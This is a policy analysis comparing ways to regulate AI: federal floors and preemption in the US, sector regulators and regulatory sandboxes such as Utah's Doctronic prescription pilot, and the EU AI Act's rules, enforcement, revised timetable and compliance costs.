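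A second study, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015, early draft), found that the effect spread to competitors. After the rule, national banks became about 14 percent more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, and their borrowers' credit scores averaged 40 points lower than before. Lenders still under state law could not copy the penalties, so they offered other risky terms that the states had not restricted. They became 7 percent more likely to make adjustable-rate loans and 4 to 5 percent more likely to make loans that put off repaying the principal. This happened mainly in counties where national banks had a large market share, and the rival lenders' loans there also became 3.5 percent more likely to default.

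*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) keeps both main findings of the 2015 draft and adds that the rivals attracted borrowers with low introductory rates. If the rivals that took more risks included independent companies, Ding and colleagues had an imperfect comparison group, and their 20 percent figure is probably too low. But preemption was far from the main cause of the mortgage crisis. By the 2015 draft's estimate, its direct effect explains about 10 percent of the growth in these risky features.

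Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, found that the policy raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006, and that this increase was associated with faster growth in house prices and more local jobs. Late payments fell during the boom and rose in the bust, so the policy would have looked successful to an official who evaluated it in 2006. Early evaluations of looser AI rules have the same problem wherever the benefits are immediate and the harm is rare or delayed.

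State legislatures could not make their laws apply to national banks again once the damage was clear. Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to narrow the OCC's power to preempt state law, more than six years after the OCC's rule and after a financial crisis.

### Who can correct a federal mistake?

The legal scholar William Buzbee described this danger before the crisis peaked. *Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee, 2007) argues that a federal floor, which guards against too little regulation, differs in kind from a ceiling, which guards against too much. A floor leaves states and courts free to respond when the federal rule turns out to be weak or out of date. A ceiling, which Buzbee calls a "unitary federal choice", puts every later decision in the hands of one institution, which may be slow, badly informed or too close to the industry. Lawsuits matter in this argument because they bring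 out information that a regulator may never have seen.

Supporters of free markets reply that they want a single final choice because it lets manufacturers plan with confidence. Mortgage lenders did benefit from that certainty after 2004. But Buzbee argues that nobody should be confident that one institution, deciding at one time, will get the rule right.

The argument doesn't hold if a federal floor is too strict, because no state can relax it. Only Washington can fix the mistake, just as under a ceiling. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse federal nuclear and drug regulators of slowing innovation well beyond what safety requires. This is a good reason for Congress to limit an AI floor to duties it is fairly sure about.

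Air travel is the best example of a field where uniform rules were worth having. Military and civilian aircraft once flew under separate rules, and after several fatal collisions Congress created a single federal aviation agency in 1958. Flying has become far safer since then, although better aircraft and radar also contributed. One pilot's safety depends on what other pilots do, so a state that wrote its own stricter air traffic rules could have made everyone less safe. Few AI rules carry this risk, since a second audit in Illinois does not make a model more dangerous in Texas. Uniformity could matter similarly for hidden labels on AI-generated images, which software everywhere must be able to read, and for emergency orders, where conflicting instructions could waste time.

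Food labels are a better match for the July FRONTIER Act. In the late 1980s manufacturers feared having to follow different labeling laws in each state and asked Congress to override those laws. Congress wrote demanding rules and let states enforce them but not change them. The labels seem to have affected what people bought. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of New York grocery stores in which the fattiest salad dressings lost the most market share once labels became compulsory. A ceiling can therefore do good if the federal rule is strong from the start and does not need frequent revision. AI rules would need more revision than food labels, because the signs of a dangerous model are less stable than fat content.

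Congress can also impose a ceiling later if a floor proves too permissive. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. The law took effect in July 2016, and within a month President Obama signed a federal law overriding it. Congress was much slower to undo its preemption of state mortgage laws. The food industry wanted Vermont's law overridden, whereas the borrowers who needed the state mortgage laws restored were scattered and had little influence. Two cases do not prove a rule, but these suggest that Congress can add a ceiling more easily than it can remove one.

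### Would a floor work for models that change every few months?

In these fields, federal floors worked best when one state's rule did not affect products sold in other states, when it was easy to tell which rule was stricter, and when someone collected comparable results from every state. The table applies these conditions to three kinds of AI rule.

| Condition | Audits and reports on frontier models | Rules on how developers train models | Rules for employers, hospitals and other deployers |
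|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same in other states | Usually | No | Often |
| It is easy to tell which rule is stricter | For deadlines and frequency, yes | Rarely | Depends on the rule |
| Comparable results exist for every state | Not while incident reports stay confidential | No | Only if states or a federal agency collect them |

Rules for deployers most resemble minimum wage laws, and audit and reporting requirements resemble breach notification laws. In both cases, the record supports a federal floor, provided that Congress also pays for data collection. All the breach studies relied on the FTC's complaint database, and no such database exists for AI.

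Speed is a problem for every design. HIPAA's privacy rules took seven years to go from statute to compliance. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and had released GPT-6 Astra by September, in less than half the time the EPA spent on a single California waiver. A federal minimum that named particular tests would be out of date before most companies had to comply. Duties to assess risks, report incidents and admit auditors should last longer, because they do not depend on how a model works. States can then add details sooner than Congress could, though they are not always quick either.

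Training rules are the hard case. Congress could borrow from the car-emission system by allowing a single stricter state standard alongside the federal one and letting other states adopt it only word for word, so that developers never faced more than two standards. Unlike the car-emission system, this one would not require a federal waiver for the stricter standard. If enough voters in other states objected to that standard, Congress could preempt it, as it did Vermont's GMO labeling law.

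## Experiments by sector regulators and in regulatory sandboxes

A regulator that already supervises medicine, insurance, finance or road vehicles can also try new AI rules in its field. It knows what normal practice looks like and can usually demand records. For example, an insurance examiner does not need a new AI statute to ask why a company's software rejected a claim.

Some of these experiments change the rules for a whole industry. Others take place in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator relaxes particular rules for one company for a limited time and monitors the results.

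### Medical devices that change after approval

The maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker wants to retrain several times a year. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

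The company files the plan with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess the effects of the changes. If the FDA authorizes the device and its plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one.

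Suppose a program flags suspected bleeding on brain scans, and its maker expects to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. The plan could require the maker to test each new version on 1,000 scans that were not used in training and release it only if it detects at least 95 percent of the bleeds. A version that passes can go to hospitals immediately. If the maker wants the program to find tumors as well, it has to file a new application, because the plan covers only bleeding.

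This makes improvements faster without lowering the standard, since the FDA and the company agree on the pass mark before anyone sees the results. The company still runs the tests, so the FDA has to rely on the company's records and on inspections. The method also depends on the device having a narrow purpose. The developer of a general chatbot could not list every medical use that might change when it retrains the model.

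### The insurance bulletin

Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945. The states' chief insurance regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules that each state can adopt, alter or ignore.

The NAIC (2023) approved a model bulletin on AI under which regulators expect every insurer to have a written program for using AI responsibly, overseen by senior managers who answer to the board. The program should cover everything from pricing to fraud detection, and include an inventory of predictive models and checks for declines in performance as conditions change. Insurers remain responsible for decisions they make with models bought from other companies. The bulletin encourages insurers to test for unfair discrimination but doesn't specify a test or a passing threshold.

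The bulletin explains how existing laws on unfair trade practices, claims and pricing apply to AI, so a commissioner can issue it without a legislative vote, which helped it spread quickly. By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, according to the NAIC (2026) list. Twenty of those states and the District adopted it in 2024, the other four states did so in 2025, and none did in the first four months of 2026.

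Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia are on the list along with Illinois, Massachusetts and Washington, a welcome exception to the partisan pattern that DellaVigna and Kim found. Commissioners meet several times a year and work from the same drafts, which probably helps. The bulletin is also mild enough that few people had a reason to fight it.

Researchers can learn more from the states that wrote their own rules. Colorado's regulations for life insurers are more prescriptive than the NAIC model bulletin (InsureReinsure, *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted*, 2024), and in October 2025 the state extended its rules to car and health insurance. A researcher could compare what similar drivers pay in Colorado and in neighboring Nebraska, which uses the bulletin, before and after that date.

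Regulators are also starting to collect comparable information. In March 2026, 12 states began piloting a common set of questions about insurers' AI (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). Some states included the questions in scheduled examinations, while others sent a separate questionnaire (PYMNTS, *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, 2026). An insurer may answer more carefully when an examiner can check its files. Industry groups had asked for the pilot to be voluntary (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). The commissioners planned to adopt a final version of the questions at their fall meeting.

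It is much less clear whether the bulletin has protected any policyholders. A 2025 legal review, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*, found no sign of significant enforcement. In November 2026, California, which has its own guidance, was still asking insurers how they used AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

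### The United Kingdom's sector-led approach

The United Kingdom has made sector regulation its national policy. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It did not create an AI regulator or give the principles the force of law.

If a British bank uses AI to decide on loans, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks at how the bank treats its customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office looks at how the bank uses their data. Where existing law does not fit, Parliament can write a new law for one sector. For example, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the person in the driver's seat, legally responsible for how an authorized self-driving car drives itself.

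As of December 2026 the UK still has no general AI statute. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models, the companies that the sector approach covers least well. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers cooperate voluntarily. In October 2025 the government proposed "AI Growth Labs", which would relax selected rules for supervised trials in several sectors.

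British regulators can try different methods, as American states can, but their results are harder to compare because they oversee different sectors. If the FCA requires explanations for AI decisions and the medicines regulator requires human review, comparing rejected loans with missed tumors won't show which rule works better. Two states that regulate the same kind of loan differently provide a much better test.

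### One sandbox from application to exit

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in July 2024 and can negotiate temporary relief from state rules with individual companies. Its early agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental-health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The office's work on mental-health chatbots contributed to a 2025 state law that put new duties on their suppliers.

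The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, a company that wants its AI to renew prescriptions. Utah normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals. Doctronic's application included a safety plan and a list of about 190 common drugs, with no controlled substances or injections. Utah doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list, and the company removed several riskier drugs before the launch.

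The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains a 12-month waiver under which the state's licensing division will not penalize Doctronic for practicing without a license when its AI renews a prescription. The waiver also protects doctors who lend their names to renewals without dealing with the patient. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in its advertising without written permission.

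In return, Doctronic accepts conditions that an ordinary clinic does not face. The AI must tell patients that it is an AI and explain how to complain to the state. Patients prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle, and the company checks a prescription database. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes, and sends doubtful cases to a doctor.

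Human review decreases in three phases. A doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every decision afterward. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company has described the second phase as a check of only 10 percent of cases. The state should hold the company to the stricter terms in their signed agreement.

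Doctronic reports every month on requests accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with the AI, and complaints, and it must report any harm it learns of. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and either the first or a second doctor supported 97 percent. The AI therefore recommended renewal without either doctor's support in about two of every 100 requests. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in about nine of the 28 requests per 100 that it did not approve.

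The numbers are encouraging, but the doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI hadn't asked about. The state has started an independent review. Putting ordinary renewals through the same review would help, since busy clinics often approve them without looking closely at recent test results.

After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have strong evidence of benefits (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The trial is too small to rule out uncommon harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients is seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could plausibly be as high as one in 80.

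The strongest challenge came from the state's own experts on the Utah Medical Licensing Board. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state kept the pilot running and later set up a joint working group with the board.

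Two weeks after the letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended substantial changes. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and screening patients for signs of bleeding before renewing blood thinners. It also recommended that Doctronic delete a term stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

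The office did not require access to each patient's full medical record. It acknowledged that such records matter most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats. But about 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people who would benefit most. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that it record why patients refuse, which would at least show how serious the obstacle is.

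Either side can end the agreement at any time. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and cannot fix the problem, the waiver ends and normal enforcement resumes. The company can ask for one extension of up to 12 months, and it must send the state a final report within 30 days of the trial's end. A successful trial would not give the company permanent permission. For the service to continue, the state would have to change its law or find another legal route. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, which leaves little time to learn how the AI performs without a doctor approving each renewal.

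Frazier compares a well-run state policy trial to the clinical trials the FDA oversees. Doctronic's phases resemble those of a drug trial, which starts with few patients and close supervision. But a good drug trial also assigns some patients to the usual treatment. Utah could do the same by randomly offering some volunteers the AI and others a quick appointment with a doctor, then counting missed doses, side effects and hospital visits in both groups.

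### How other AI sandboxes differ

| Sandbox | What it can relax | How long a trial can last | What the company or regulator reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's Doctronic agreement | Named state licensing and telehealth rules | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 12 months | Monthly company data, reports of harm and a final report |
| Texas | State licensing and other rules, but not the bans in its AI act | Up to 36 months | Quarterly company reports on performance, risks and user feedback |
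| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten | Company reports, including incidents of harm within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 57 | Little; mainly protection from fines | Set in an agreed plan | A regulator's exit report on each trial and public annual reports |

The Texas sandbox, created by the state's 2025 AI act, resembles Utah's but allows longer trials, of up to three years. A company must describe its product's benefits and explain how it will limit harm to consumers, privacy and public safety. The state's technology department runs the program and needs the consent of whichever agency enforces the rule being waived. The act took effect in January 2026, so a full-length trial could not end before 2029.

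Neither state can waive a federal rule. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025 but not yet law, would allow such waivers. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would send the request to the agency responsible for the rule. If the agency missed its deadline, normally 90 days, the White House office could presume that the agency did not object. The office could also overrule a refusal.

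The time limit would stop agencies from blocking an application by ignoring it. But an agency with too few AI specialists might lose control of a safety rule because it was busy. Waivers lasting ten years also look more like permanent exemptions than trials. A better bill would let an agency's refusal stand unless a court found it unreasonable, and would make each renewal depend on published results.

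The European Union uses the word "sandbox" differently, to mean a program in which a company and a national regulator agree on a plan to develop and test a product before sale, and the regulator explains how the law applies. Article 57 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one by August 2026, alone or with other countries. A company that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith will not be fined under the act, though it remains liable for damage to others. Afterward it can use the regulator's exit report as evidence that it complies.

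A European sandbox therefore mostly tests how to comply with the rules, and reveals less about whether a rule is necessary. It could still expose a bad rule. For example, if ten companies in different countries all could not understand a documentation requirement, the annual reports should make that obvious.

### What financial sandboxes have shown

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance, because they became popular there after the FCA opened the first one in 2016. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied British financial-technology firms. The FCA admitted firms in groups at different times, so the researchers could compare firms that had just entered the sandbox with firms still outside it, much as Romanosky and colleagues did with states' breach laws. This comparison helps separate the sandbox's effect from a general boom in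 investment.

Firms that entered the sandbox raised 15 percent more capital afterward, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 percent, so a firm with a 10 percent chance of finding an investor would have a 15 percent chance after entering. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found benefits that extended beyond the participants.

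The timing of entry could still bias the estimate, because a firm may apply just as it becomes ready to seek investors and would then have raised some of the later funding anyway. But the result is good evidence that sandboxes help young firms, and lawmakers who want more competition in AI should take it seriously.

Increases in funding, survival and patents do not show that sandboxes protect customers, because all three can rise while a product overcharges people or rejects them unfairly. Investors may treat admission as a sign of official approval and give a bad product more money to grow. Utah's restriction on advertising is a sensible precaution, but investors can still learn of a firm's admission from the news. To find out whether sandboxes protect customers, regulators would need to record losses, complaints and wrongly refused applications among a sandbox firm's customers and compare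 them with those of similar customers elsewhere.

### Where sector experiments fall short

The same general-purpose model may help an insurer assess claims, a hospital summarize records and a bank answer customers. Each sector's regulator can check the companies it oversees, but none has clear responsibility for a flaw in the underlying model. The NAIC bulletin tells insurers to seek the right to audit their AI suppliers "where appropriate and available", but a small insurer has little chance of getting that right from a frontier developer. The commissioners have considered a registry of outside suppliers of models and data, which Alston & Bird notes would not be a licensing system.

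The best argument for combining sector regulation with a federal floor for frontier developers is that one finding about a model can help regulators in several sectors. If a federal auditor found that a model often invented facts in long documents, insurance and hospital regulators could all use the finding. Without a shared duty to report such problems, each regulator might have to discover the flaw for itself.

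Regulators also vary in expertise and power. The FDA can demand evidence before a device goes on sale, while an insurance department often examines a model after the company has used it on thousands of people. Medical experts helped Utah's AI office before Doctronic's launch, but flecainide stayed on the list until licensing board members objected publicly. A sandbox office should have to consult the relevant professional board before signing an agreement.

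A waiver can show what happens when a regulator relaxes a rule, but not whether everyone needs a stricter one. Doctronic took on extra duties, but it accepted them in exchange for its waiver, so they don't test whether every firm needs such duties. A firm that expects to fail a bias test, for example, will not volunteer for a sandbox that requires one.

Sector regulators can also test a stricter rule by randomly choosing which companies must follow it first. An insurance commissioner with the necessary authority could plan to require yearly bias tests from all large car insurers, with half the insurers, chosen by lottery, starting a year early. By comparing the two groups' prices, complaints and refusals during that year, the commissioner could learn whether the tests were worth their cost before requiring them of everyone.

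## The European Union's single comprehensive law

The European Union (EU) covers AI in hospitals, banks, workplaces and police work with a single law, the AI Act of 2024. It applies directly in all 27 member states, so national parliaments do not write their own versions. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI there or people there use what their systems produce. A Texas firm that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Paris would have to comply.

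Most of the Act's duties apply to providers, which develop AI and sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it.

### Bans, high-risk systems, transparency and large models

Article 5 bans a few uses of AI outright, according to the text archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024). Nobody may use AI to build a facial-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, or to predict solely from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

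*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers an ordinary image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

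The longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and border control.

Transparency duties apply to many more products. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must disclose deepfakes. Providers of image, audio, video and text generators must also mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial. The Omnibus gave providers of generators already on sale four extra months to add these marks but did not delay the duties on chatbots and deepfakes, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

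General-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have separate rules based mainly on computing power. According to CSIS, a provider needs technical documentation and a copyright policy once a model's training reaches 10²³ operations. At 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The provider must then evaluate and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

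Those duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to explain how a company can meet them. The Code calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find qualified ones. Companies complained that this went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's drafters, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign still has to obey the Act but must find another way to show that it does.

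### One hiring tool, from design to inspection

Suppose a Dutch company with 40 employees and €4 million in annual revenue wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the Act's high-risk list, and a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. Ranking applicants involves profiling, so the company's software is high-risk. A program that only converted résumés into a common format could fall outside the category because it performs a narrow procedural task.

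The company must identify how the tool could harm applicants and reduce those risks. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must check it for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The tool must keep logs and let a human override its rankings. The company must test the tool against measures chosen in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. The company also needs a quality-management system, which is a set of written procedures for tasks such as data handling and incident reporting.

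Before selling the tool, the company performs a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets these requirements. Companies assess hiring tools themselves, under the "internal control" procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark found on European toys and appliances, and registers the tool in an EU database.

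The EU law does not require an outside body to inspect a hiring tool before it goes on sale, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor to test such tools for bias. If self-assessment works badly, the Commission, the EU's executive, can require outside assessments of hiring tools without new legislation.

An employer that buys the tool must assign a trained person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI. If the tool will affect existing staff, the employer must tell them and their representatives beforehand.

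Once the tool is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it. If Spanish applicants complained that it marked down women returning from maternity leave, the Spanish authority could demand the company's records and order it to fix the problem. If the company did not, the authority could take the tool off the Spanish market and notify the other EU countries. Those countries would have to act against the tool too, unless another authority or the Commission objected within three months.

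The maximum fine for most violations is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but small companies face the lower of the two. For the Dutch company, the maximum would be €120,000.

These high-risk duties will not apply to hiring tools until December 2, 2027. A tool already on sale by then will stay exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of it. Most software changes often enough to lose this exemption eventually, but the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and leave a poor design unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

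### Why a member state may not simply add stricter rules

The AI Act mostly uses full harmonization, the EU practice of setting one rule that member states may neither weaken nor strengthen (in American terms, both a floor and a ceiling). Its opening recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bars national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

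Germany, for example, might decide that self-assessment is too weak and require an outside audit of every hiring tool before sale. The Act lets providers sell such tools after an internal assessment, so the German requirement would conflict with it.

The Act is meant to protect the EU's single market. Some countries had begun to consider their own AI laws. According to the Act's third recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 3*, differing national rules could fragment the market and leave companies unsure of their obligations.

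The main exception is for workers: Article 2(11) allows national laws and collective agreements that protect them more strongly when their employers use AI. Spain already had such a law, which since 2021 has required companies to tell worker representatives how algorithms operate if they affect working conditions or access to jobs. Collective agreements have so far done less. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* cites a 2024 survey of European service-sector unions in which only 20 percent reported an agreement that addressed AI.

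Germany could try to use this exception by forbidding employers to use unaudited hiring tools. That might amount to banning their sale. The EU's Court of Justice would have to decide whether the rule was really worker protection and whether job applicants count as workers. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem when California worded a rule for slaughterhouses as a ban on selling meat.

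Member states can also pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, such as police use of facial recognition. Police may use it in real time in public places only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and only for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim. The Act does not cover military or national-security uses.

The EU's treaties give countries another, very narrow route to a stricter rule. A country can ask the Commission to approve one if new scientific evidence reveals a problem specific to that country that affects the environment or the working environment. This resembles California's waiver for car emissions, except that the Commission normally has six months to answer, and a request it leaves unanswered counts as approved.

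Member countries can still legislate on subjects the Act does not cover. In September 2025 Italy passed a law that makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime and requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI. It is unclear how far such rules can go before they become a forbidden restriction on AI itself.

The EU has chosen a floor for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. Its 2024 directive on platform work limits how the apps can use algorithms to manage them and lets countries give them more protection. National governments had until December 2, 2026 to put it into law. The EU therefore does not regard full harmonization as the only workable way to regulate AI across borders.

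### The AI Office and the national authorities

The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the other rules.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office would supervise OpenAI if it sold a hiring tool based on its own model, but the Dutch authority would supervise the Dutch company if it built a similar tool on OpenAI's model. National authorities would oversee the employers that bought either tool.

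Central enforcement makes sense for a model that is the same in every country, because few national authorities could afford to hire the experts needed to examine it. It also avoids a problem with the EU's privacy law, which leaves Ireland to lead many of the biggest cases because so many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

The drawback is that nobody else can step in if the AI Office does too little. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the office to investigate, and the office must reply within four months but can decline. Under the American FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could sue a frontier developer if the federal government did not. The American bill is better designed on this point, although the AI Office would have much stronger powers than a state. It can enter a company's premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties.

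The EU's 27 national governments have organized national enforcement in different ways. Spain created a special AI agency, while Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies. A specialized agency can build AI expertise more easily, but a bank or medical regulator already knows its industry.

### How the scope compares with American state laws

The Act also covers far more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The table, based mainly on CSIS's analysis, compares those laws with the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

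| | EU rules on models with systemic risk | Frontier laws in the three states |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Smaller companies and models | No revenue test; the AI Office can add models below the threshold | The main duties apply only above a revenue threshold |
| Risks to assess | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control, and loss of control |
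| Incidents to report | Include one death, a serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Mainly injuries or deaths, and events linked to a catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 24 hours for imminent danger; otherwise 72 hours or 15 days |

The AI Office can, on its own, bring a dangerous model under the rules even if it is small and was cheap to train, which addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047. California's legislature would have to amend the law to do the same.

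Some American rules are stricter than the EU's. Most of the American deadlines are shorter, and Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers, while the Act itself leaves outside evaluation optional.

The wider definition of an incident might have covered the Hugging Face hack, which California's law missed. Under the Code, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the models that escaped were not yet on sale in Europe, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the hack there either. Both systems may therefore need to cover escapes during internal tests.

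### Late standards and a new timetable

The Act's high-risk requirements are general, and companies expected technical standards to fill in the details. A hiring company needs to know, for example, how to test whether its data is "sufficiently representative". A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked Europe's standards organizations to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Some countries were also late in setting up their enforcement authorities.

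The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of February 2, 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It was still producing drafts in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out the changes that became the Omnibus. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start soon after the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan, and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The final law uses fixed dates.

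The table shows the timetable in force in December 2026, mainly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans and a duty to train staff in using AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement of the bans and of the rules on general-purpose models |
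| December 2, 2026 | The new bans on sexual deepfake systems; marking of output from older generators |
| August 2, 2027 | Every country should have a regulatory sandbox |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The delays alone did not weaken the Act's requirements. The law firm CMS argued in *Digital omnibus on AI* that they merely recognized what was technically and institutionally possible. But other parts of the Omnibus did soften the rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to support their learning. Industrial machinery moved out of the Act's main system and will get equivalent AI requirements under its own safety law. Lawmakers also tightened some rules, adding the ban on sexual deepfake systems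 and cutting the proposed grace period for marking AI output from six months to four.

The Omnibus looks like a reasonable correction of a badly planned timetable. Enforcing the high-risk rules without standards or regulators would have cost companies money without reliably protecting anyone. The EU also acted fairly quickly, taking about eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. Colorado had similar trouble with its own high-risk AI law and replaced it, whereas the EU has kept most of the Act's requirements.

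Still, the delay means applicants will wait 16 more months for protection from badly designed hiring tools, and full harmonization makes it legally risky for a country to protect them in the meantime with a general law of its own. Companies that prepared early spent money that their competitors could put off, which may persuade more companies to wait next time. The changes also took effect only six days before the original deadline. A second postponement in 2027 would be much stronger evidence that the law's design itself does not work.

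### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before the EU had settled the Act's final wording. The Commission estimated in its impact assessment that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total would be at most 8.5 percent of the system's value. These forecasts come from a study that divided each requirement into tasks and multiplied the estimated hours by wages.

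A company without a quality-management system would pay far more, which the study estimated at €193,000 to €330,000. For the Dutch company in the example, that is 5 to 8 percent of its annual revenue. The Omnibus lets more small firms use a simplified version of the system, which should reduce the cost, but the requirement will still burden them much more than Google.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that the prediction applied the study's highest figure to all AI spending, although they expected only about a tenth of AI systems to be high-risk. The figure of about 17 percent in the American debate also comes from this study. It is an upper estimate for companies that start with none of the required practices, so applying it to AI in general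 would be misleading.

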